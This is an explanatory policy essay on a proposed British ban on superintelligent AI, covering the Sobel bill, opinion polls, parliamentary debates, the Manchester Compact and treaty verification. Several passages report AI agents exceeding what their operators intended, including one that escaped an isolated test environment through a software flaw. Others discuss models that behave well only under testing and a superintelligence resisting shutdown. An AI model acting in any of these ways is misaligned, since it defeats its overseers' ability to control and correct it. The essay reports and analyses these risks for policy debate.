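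Sobel still seems to think of the ban as temporary. According to Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. That reason for a ban would no longer apply if somebody found out how. In PoliticsHome he cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Sobel wrote that his bill "gives legs to this plan", but nothing in the draft corresponds to the word "yet". *A Narrow Path*, an earlier ControlAI plan, sought a response that would solve the problem for "at least 20 years", which is a minimum, not an end date.

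On paper, Hinton therefore backed a bill stricter than his own remarks. On 7 September he objected to developing superintelligence now, while there is no scientific consensus that people can do it safely. If a consensus formed, his stated objection would no longer apply, but the offences in the bill would remain. In practice the difference is smaller, because few criminal laws have an expiry date and a supporter could reasonably assume that Parliament would repeal this one when the science changed.

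The bill is stricter on developers than the statement Hinton signed, but it leaves politicians freer to lift the ban. No Parliament can bind its successors, so a future government with a majority could repeal the ban while scientists were still divided and the public was still opposed, which the statement rules out.

Clause 32 also sets no conditions for ending the treaty that the bill requires ministers to seek. This omission matters more because Parliament can repeal a British law by itself, but changing a treaty would need other governments' agreement.

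### Which scientists, and how many?

The October statement does not specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree for a consensus to be "broad". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from less than 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Among the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio's estimate is 20 per cent, Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun's is less than 0.01 per cent. Some people count only human extinction as a catastrophe and others include a permanent loss of human power, but that difference is unlikely to explain why Hinton's lowest figure is at least a thousand times LeCun's.

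Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion than a list of famous names. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) adds that a majority remained optimistic.

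Those answers are three years old, and they don't measure whether the statement's first condition has been met. A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build superintelligence can give a very low figure without knowing how to control one. Still, a median of 5 per cent means that at least half of those who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or more, which is far from a consensus on safety.

Results also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question before the discussion began, and their mean was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. The comparison is rough, because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But anyone choosing experts for the statement's purposes would face a milder version of the same problem. People often go into AI safety research because they are worried,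 and many of those who know most about the leading models work for companies that want to build superintelligence.

To test the condition, a survey would have to ask experts whether a particular project, with its methods and rules, will be safe. Someone would also have to decide which experts to ask, and what share of them must agree, before either side knew which list of experts would favor it.

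### How climate scientists did it

Climate research shows how much depends on those choices. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, of whom about 82 per cent thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Among the climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 out of 77 agreed. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers instead of surveying scientists. About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97 per cent of the rest said they were.

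These counts came after long work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's scientists assess the published research, and its member governments approve the summaries line by line. In 1990 the scientists thought the warming so far might still be natural variation. In 2021, after 31 more years of temperature readings, they called human influence "unequivocal".

AI has the beginnings of such a body in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and some thirty governments support. The first full edition, published in January 2025, found that experts' views on loss of control ranged from considering it implausible to considering it likely. Later editions may narrow that range, but the task is harder than the climate panel's was, because AI researchers would have to agree on a forecast about a system that nobody has built, while climatologists were explaining warming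 that had already happened.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers the most concrete suggestions for when a ban could be lifted. It suggests waiting until alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has been solving its problems successfully for years, and until there is settled agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. A track record is a better test than a vote because outsiders can check it. The monitored project matters because the Statement on Superintelligence requires consensus that superintelligence "will be" developed safely, not only that it could be.

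The paper's authors accept that a pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather prepare for a long one and shorten it later. The trouble with a long ban is that it gets harder to keep. By their figures, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. Over five years that makes:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

A training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would then need only about 41, so the paper would restrict research into better training methods as well as the training itself. It also acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A ban could therefore end because somebody was about to break it, even if neither of the statement's conditions had been met.

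### What the public would have to accept

The poll that the Future of Life Institute published three days before the statement is a natural starting point for assessing public buy-in. The polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers thought such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

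*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the firm Bryson Gillette, groups people by whether they are "bought in". The table splits the largest of these groups in two and adds what each group would presumably think if scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe.

| View of superhuman AI | Share | If scientists confirmed it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% | Still opposed |
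| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% | In favour |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Unclear |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | In favour |

The first two rows make up the 64 per cent that the institute publicised. Hardin described them all as people who wanted no superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety, but nearly half of them said "never". If safety were completely solved and people kept to their answers, support for lifting a ban would reach about 50 per cent, or 66 per cent if everyone in the ambiguous group also agreed. The statement does not specify what share counts as "strong" support, but 50 per cent surely would not be enough.

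Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent supported the present course of "fast, unregulated development". That figure includes only people who wanted development as quickly as possible. About 11 per cent more were content with normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the present course. When Max Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, he was counting this 11 per cent and the undecided on his side. A fairer estimate of support for carrying on as before is 16 per cent, which is still very low.

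Some of the answers also reflected weakly held views. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, slow and heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. An advocacy group paid for the poll, although the description that respondents read mentioned benefits as well as risks.

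Explaining the technology better would not necessarily increase public support. Of those who knew most about what AI can already do, 72 per cent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. The more knowledgeable group was also older, and older people were generally warier, so knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

American polls from 2026 suggest that people are cautious about AI but not especially keen on a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that most supported measures to deploy AI safely over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found mixed views about AI's effects among American adults in July. These results conflict less with the earlier poll than they appear to, because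 the June survey asked about advanced AI in general, and someone who wants superhuman AI only when it is safe might call that a ban or a safety measure, depending on which the pollster offers.

None of this measures British opinion, which is what would matter for repealing a British law. The British public also could not consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would have to live with a superintelligence built in London too.

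### Could Parliament consent on the public's behalf?

Britain has lifted a scientific ban in stages before. The law prohibited clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA, but in 2008 Parliament added a power to allow an exception to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass to their children. The fertility regulator then had an expert panel review the safety evidence three times and held a public consultation. In February 2015 MPs approved the exception by 382 votes to 128.

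The vote in that case came last, after separate work on the science and on public opinion. A vote alone would be weaker evidence of consent. Labour won nearly two thirds of the seats in the Commons in 2024 with about a third of the votes, and MPs usually vote with their party. A government that wanted the tax revenue from superintelligence might win a Commons vote even if most of the public objected. A sensible reading of "strong public buy-in" would require both a vote in Parliament and several years of support in the polls, since a single alarming incident could move opinion a long way.

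A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's piece on the statement asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. Mitochondrial donation came close, but the reader has a point about most other technologies. People usually come to accept a technology by using it or seeing their neighbours use it, and a ban on development prevents that.

### Can anyone show safety before building the system?

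According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, Dean Ball raised the corresponding problem about safety, asking how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it. If nobody can, the ban needs an exception for a "sanctioned venue" where researchers build the system to test it. Governments would run this venue, which Ball thought "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His prediction of such a venue was fair, since the monitored worldwide project in *An International Agreement* is much like what he had in mind.

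The statement requires only a broad consensus, not proof; "until proven safe" is Ball's phrase. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. He accepts that this level would be above zero, because never building superintelligence would also have large downsides.

Scientists have judged a catastrophic risk in advance at least once. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some of those involved worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Des Browne recounts in RUSI that they did the calculations, concluded that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. They could calculate the risk because they had a well-tested theory of how atomic nuclei react, and no comparable theory predicts what a neural network will do after training. Browne contrasts the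 1945 test with AI today, because leading AI researchers are not reporting that they have calculated the risk and found it negligible.

Without such a theory, researchers can experiment on weaker systems. They might test a control method on a model less capable than its supervisors, predict how the method will perform on a stronger model, and then check the prediction. If their predictions held up over many steps, they would be more confident about the next step. Aircraft designers similarly test models in wind tunnels before anyone flies the aircraft.

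The last step is the difficult one. *An International Agreement* warns that much harder problems are likely to appear only when AI is so advanced that people could not recover from a failure. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only because of the test. Nobody has settled how close to superintelligence a test system may come before the test itself counts as development that the statement would prohibit.

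Researchers could avoid that problem by studying only existing models. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, concedes that this might help people design AI deliberately instead of growing it through training. But it predicts that partial understanding would come long before full understanding. Partial understanding could well be enough to make models more powerful but not to make them safe.

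So Ball is right that the conditions might never be met and the ban might in effect be permanent. The statement would still be coherent. If nobody can find good evidence that superintelligence would be safe, that is a reason not to build it for anyone who thinks the possible loss is worse than missing out on the benefits.

The Sobel bill adds to the difficulty. A British laboratory could keep studying its existing models, but training a series of stronger ones to test whether its controls still worked would risk improving a listed skill.

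### A controllable system under both documents

Suppose that by 2040 a London laboratory has a design for a superintelligence and a method of controlling it. Smaller versions have run for ten years without escaping control, and 95 per cent of a panel chosen in advance expect this particular project to be safe and controllable. This meets the statement's first condition. If the public is also strongly in favour, nothing in the statement rules out the project.

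The laboratory would probably still be committing a crime under the Sobel bill, because clause 3 depends on what a system is able to do to the British state, and controlling the system does not remove that ability. The system could still shut down police networks if its operator told it to, and an obedient superintelligence would be ideal for an operator planning a coup.

The laboratory could argue that a system "can" do only what its controls allow. This is a better argument than the one about a locked building, because controls inside the system change how it behaves. But the controls would have to constrain the owner too. Bengio set that higher standard when the statement was launched, calling for AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". A superhuman system that met this standard might fall outside clause 3.

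Even so, the laboratory would not be safe from prosecution. A system that outperformed everyone at programming would almost certainly be better at hacking than earlier models, and clause 7 covers work designed to improve that ability. If prosecutors alleged recklessness instead, the laboratory's ten years of work on control would count for little under clause 8. Even a Home Secretary who agreed with every scientist on the panel would have no power to approve the project. Del Schlangen complained in Reason that the American bill would punish developers today for what AI might do tomorrow. That objection would be stronger here, because by then there would be good evidence that the system would not do it.

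Parliament could deal with this case by adding a clause that lets ministers suspend the offences for a named project after an independent scientific panel has reported and both Houses have voted in favour. The draft already requires such a vote before ministers can add a fifth skill to the list. The risk is that companies would start lobbying for the exception as soon as the Act came into force, and that a minister in a hurry might accept a weak report. Without the clause, ministers would need a new Act, which is slower to pass and gives opponents more chances to object. Someone who thinks we could not recover from a first mistake could reasonably prefer that, but it is a stricter policy than waiting for scientists to agree.

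## How did governments respond, and could one country's ban work?

No government has banned superintelligence. In October 2026 Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found proposals to ban it in Britain, the European Union and the United States, but no country that had passed such a law. British ministers refused to support the Sobel bill. They are now asking other countries to agree that people must stay in control of AI, but such an agreement would not in itself stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

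### Replies to the October 2025 statement

The statement had no visible effect in Washington. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, told the House of Lords that the United States had rejected moratoria. Eleven months after the statement, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that Congress had still done little to rein in the industry and that Donald Trump was resisting calls for more oversight.

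The leading companies kept building more capable models, though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved some way towards the signatories' position. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries did the same. He risked little by saying this, since he could be fairly sure that they wouldn't, but it shows that he would need assurance about his rivals before stopping.

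The British government was non-committal. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told an MP on 3 December 2025 that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The House of Lords debates

Peers raised superintelligence at least four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. On the first occasion, one peer urged the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These proposals outlined most of the Sobel bill eight months before it appeared. On 26 January, the government replied to a question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could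 achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Lord Hunt got a fuller debate on 29 January, when he asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support. The speakers mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a moratorium could work (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that a risk of 10 per cent or so was significant but still opposed a one-sided moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, concluded after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He asked the government to consult on regulating general-purpose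 AI, including whether the law should compel companies to open their models for safety testing.

Lord Strasburger, by contrast, called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", but admitted that they would be hard to agree and harder to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford thought an international moratorium was the only safe course until machines had something like wisdom and love and could be shut down safely.

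Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, neither accepted nor rejected the idea. She said that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Lord Clement-Jones had already objected that once a system is more intelligent than its regulator, nobody can regulate its use sector by sector. The objection is strong because the government's approach depends on someone being able to withdraw a product that goes wrong. Baroness Lloyd ended by arguing that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive in AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Lord Hunt had asked her to consider.

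On 3 February another minister, Lord Leong, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He promised to legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, cited the October statement and its signatures in these exchanges. Lord Clement-Jones repeated the statement's two conditions for lifting a ban almost word for word, but attributed them to a different appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three peers named Hinton in the debate of 29 January, mainly as an authority on how near or how serious the danger was.

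### The Sobel bill in Parliament

On 7 September 2026, the day newspapers published Hinton's remarks, Narayan told Parliament about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. By then he was minister for AI and attended Cabinet. His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), covers incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.

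Narayan drew a much milder conclusion than Hinton. He wrote that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", and he announced or recalled spending on cyber defence, including £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to rogue agents. He did not mention superintelligence. Anyone who thinks ordinary precautions would have been enough will see little need for a new crime that carries a life sentence, so the government's rejection of the Sobel bill is not surprising. Figueiredo reported that the government rejected the bill because a ban was not the "right approach", while Sobel was still waiting to present it.

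Sobel bases his case on the claim that no country could own and use a superintelligence. In PoliticsHome he called it "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to anyone else. If he is right, Britain gives up nothing of value by renouncing it.

The letter that MPs and peers sent to Andy Burnham on 11 September made the same case with stronger backing. Stan lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. They asked Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". The seventy-odd signatories are an impressive number for such a new cause, but they make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Even if they were all MPs, there would be fewer of them than the 100 a sponsor needs in the chamber to force a decision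 on a Friday.

Goldsmith tabled a written question on the day of the letter, asking what talks the government was holding with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. The Foreign Office's answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described a British-chaired network of countries that share methods for testing AI, but mentioned no negotiations on superintelligence.

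Narayan, a minister, wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Soon afterwards, at Labour's conference, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs almost certainly did not debate it, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. A single objection may have blocked the bill at 2.30pm, or Sobel may have moved it to a later Friday. Both are common for Ten Minute Rule bills. The later debate could not change the law, but Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who was to open it, planned to call for restrictions on "runaway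 machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

The campaign was growing steadily before Hinton spoke in September 2026, so the dates don't support crediting him with this activity, although it closely followed his remarks. In December 2025, Sobel was already calling in LabourList for superintelligence to be regulated. Lord Clement-Jones put ControlAI's parliamentary supporters at more than 100 in January 2026, Sobel put them at over 125 before he introduced the bill, and ControlAI claimed more than 135 by the time it published its draft. Hinton's support may have won the campaign some newspaper coverage, and a few of the people who signed the letter may have noticed it. The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, also in September, probably had more effect, and Breese credits it with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

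### The Manchester Compact

Burnham changed the government's tone on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself "without human direction", and that people might not fully understand the results or be sure of controlling them. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

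The immediate cause was a letter from the AI Security Institute dated 29 November. In the letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell said that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

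Burnham had other reasons too, none of which trace back to Hinton. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham says that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also thought that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He had spoken to Hassabis and Dario Amodei two days earlier, and said that people in the leading laboratories were asking for intervention. Byrne's committee had published many of the same principles a fortnight before.

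Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

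A company could accept all four and still try to build a superintelligence. Burnham suggested the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which is also the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing AI development.

If strictly enforced, however, the demand that AI do what people want would come close to a prohibition. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than its operators will do what they want, so a government would have to stop companies from building one. The October statement explicitly calls for a ban that stays in place while scientists are in doubt. Burnham did not explain what would happen to a company that could not show that its next system would stay under control. De Zoete and Burnikell had just told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A signatory of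 the October statement would conclude that nobody should build such systems yet, but Burnham called for an international conversation.

The compact also gives the public a smaller role than the October statement, which would let people refuse. The compact would keep them informed and give them reasons for confidence. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors. That makes sense for a hacking tool, but it does not reassure Sobel, who thinks no one would keep control of a superintelligence.

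Byrne said a more immediate problem was that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the laboratories wanted guardrails. That may be true, but an agreement that depends on their openness will need some way to deal with a company that redacts awkward evidence.

### The American bill in Washington

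Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, four days before newspapers published Hinton's remarks, so his remarks did not prompt it. They introduced it on 23 September. ABC News gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

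The bill was partly an appeal to Democrats who hope to run for president in 2028. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Some were already talking about AI, but not about a ban. That month Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI.

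Several employees of the companies the bill would restrict also supported it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their employers wanted milder measures than a ban. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

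### Would the work move abroad?

Narayan probably didn't intend it, but his remarks at the Labour conference provide a test of this objection. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners could sue, but it probably wouldn't be prosecuted.

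Even if Narayan is right, a legal obstacle to training in Britain has not kept leading AI research out of the country. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the most capable models in the world, has its headquarters in London. Companies can train their models in other countries. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator, it had to drop that part of its case because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain. Copyright may not be why companies train abroad, as electricity and computing power are often cheaper there. But the case shows that a rule about one stage of the work achieves little if a company can carry out that stage in another country.

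The Sobel bill would be harder to avoid, because it also covers research that people in London design or direct. Google would have to move staff as well as chips. Some staff would refuse to leave because they have mortgages or children at school, so the project might lose several months and a number of good researchers. That would set the company back, but most of the world's leading AI work would continue. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for Britain and all other countries. A British ban would therefore affect few of the world's AI chips, though it would affect many of its best researchers.

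The bill would also restrict one of the leading companies, Google DeepMind, while largely sparing its American rivals. Hassabis offered to pause if the others did, but the bill would make him stop even if they continued. The effect on the world's safety would depend on whether Google DeepMind is more careful than the companies that took its place, which outsiders have no good way to judge.

The minister's own position is awkward too, because if nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, the country loses nothing by banning it. The bill's rules on hacking skills and automated research would affect ordinary companies, but he didn't raise that objection, and it is an argument for a narrower bill.

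### Would rivals carry on?

Lord Markham put this objection most bluntly, arguing that a ban in Britain alone would handicap the country. He expects whoever builds the first superintelligence to take everything, and he fears North Korea or al-Qaeda more than any Western company.

Des Browne replies in RUSI that a superintelligence would not benefit the state that built it. He calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. A superintelligence could do all three, so it would take power from the state that built it as well as from that state's enemies. He argues that no state has an interest in that, so all states should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition.

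The argument works only for governments that share Browne's view of the risk. Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its control at 10 and losing control of one at minus 100. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, building one looks worthwhile:

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

At 15 per cent, the middle of the range that Hinton has given for an AI catastrophe, it does not:

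(0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 100) = −6.5

The values are invented, but 5 per cent was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad the disaster would be and still disagree about whether to race. The calculation also assumes that nobody else is building superintelligence. If a rival is certain to build it, staying out no longer removes the danger, and even a frightened government might join the race. The shared interest Browne described would help only if each side could check what the other was doing.

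It is hard to tell from public remarks what China's leaders believe. *AI Bill* (2026), an article in the small culture magazine Stanisland Magazine, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It also quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". Burnham used nearly the same words to make a demand, but Xi may have been making a prediction, and someone who is confident that people will stay in control has little reason to sign a ban. According to the same article, Trump says the United States is leading China in AI, which suggests he is not about to propose that both countries stop.

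### Could anyone hide it?

Lord Markham also argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. With today's methods he is probably wrong. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, needs:

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

That is about as much electricity as 450,000 British homes use on average. The site would need its own substation, and satellites could photograph the building and measure its heat. A terrorist group could not run such a site from a safe house. North Korea might be able to supply the electricity, but it would still have to get the chips, and almost all the best ones come from factories in Taiwan.

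However, smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This uncertainty is more worrying than any figure in the range, because an inspector who cannot tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips are missing cannot certify that nobody is using them. The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would help inspectors track new chips, but not those already sold.

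The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Its parties would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and owners of more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in places that inspectors can monitor. The second number looks absurdly small until one works out what 16 chips can do. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ between them:

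10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = about 156 million seconds, or five years

Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit would therefore need five years to reach the training cap. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a run needs, and nobody will find a few dozen chips by satellite. Lord Markham's objection is weak now but gets stronger every year, which is a reason to start any negotiations early.

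Counting chips need not be the only way to verify compliance. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledged that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of these. Whistleblowing has the best record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Whistleblowers can therefore expose violations that signing a treaty does not prevent, though in this case it took seventeen years.

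### Can a national law start a treaty?

ControlAI answers all three objections by saying that the British ban is only meant as a first step. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now and not wait for "another warning shot". The AI Security Institute's letter strengthens his point about timing, because if clear evidence of runaway progress arrives only after it has begun, a government that waits for that evidence will be late. Browne, like the bill, proposes a ban on British soil first and then a coalition of states.

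Peers offered several precedents in January. Lord Hunt mentioned the Warnock committee, which proposed in 1984 that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Scientists could then keep them alive for only two days, so the proposal is a good example of deciding early. Britain made the limit law, and many other countries adopted it without a treaty. But no government expected a military advantage from keeping embryos longer, so nobody had much reason to cheat.

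Lord Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few dozen countries signed it at first, and universal ratification took until 2009, though he told peers that every country had signed within two years. His error only slightly weakens his argument, and the earlier history supports Browne's. In 1978, when most of the world was still using these chemicals, Sweden and the United States moved to ban most aerosol sprays containing them. The American ban mattered more than the Swedish one because American companies were the largest producers, and Britain's position in AI is much closer to Sweden's.

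The protocol also eased the fear of going first, because it would come into force only after at least eleven countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Parliament could similarly pass Sobel's offences now and bring them into force when the United States and China had passed equivalents. That would take Hassabis at his word and put little burden on Britain in the meantime. Miotti would presumably object that this is another form of waiting, and the wait might be long with the present governments in Washington and Beijing.

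## Does a ban fit with what Hinton proposed before and afterwards?

In 2023 Hinton thought that nobody could stop AI development because rivals would carry on, much the same reason that Lord Markham later gave in the House of Lords. Hinton has since signed a call for a prohibition and backed a bill that contains one. In October 2026, a month after backing the bill, he reportedly said again that AI would not stop, and suggested that governments approve new models as they approve new drugs.

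### 2023: sensible but unlikely

Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He told CNN that May that people in China would carry on if people in America stopped.

PauseAI displays a remark by Hinton near the October statement. He made it the same month, at an MIT Technology Review conference, and PauseAI quotes only half of it. Hinton said that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems, but added that it was naive to think anyone would.

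So Hinton objected to a halt because he didn't expect it to happen, not because he thought it would be wrong. That makes his signature in October 2025 less of a reversal than it looks, since people can sign a statement about what governments ought to do without expecting them to do it. His support for the Sobel bill is a bigger change, because a British law would not bind anyone in China.

Between those dates he backed ordinary regulation. In August 2024 he, Bengio and Russell supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for serious dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have regulated how companies build AI without limiting how capable it could become.

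### Maternal instincts

Two months before the October statement, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He doubts that people could control a superintelligence by force. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Hinton could think of only one case, a baby with its mother, in which a less intelligent being gets its way with a more intelligent one. Hinton said of AI systems, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

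Hinton wants developers to rely less on restraints and to build systems whose own goals include people's welfare. He compares this to the relationship between a mother and her baby, who cannot make her do anything but gets what it needs because she cares what happens to it. One worry is that a system able to rewrite itself might drop those goals. Hinton answered that a mother who could switch off her concern for her child would choose not to, because she wouldn't want the child to die. He admitted that he did not know how to build a system with such goals.

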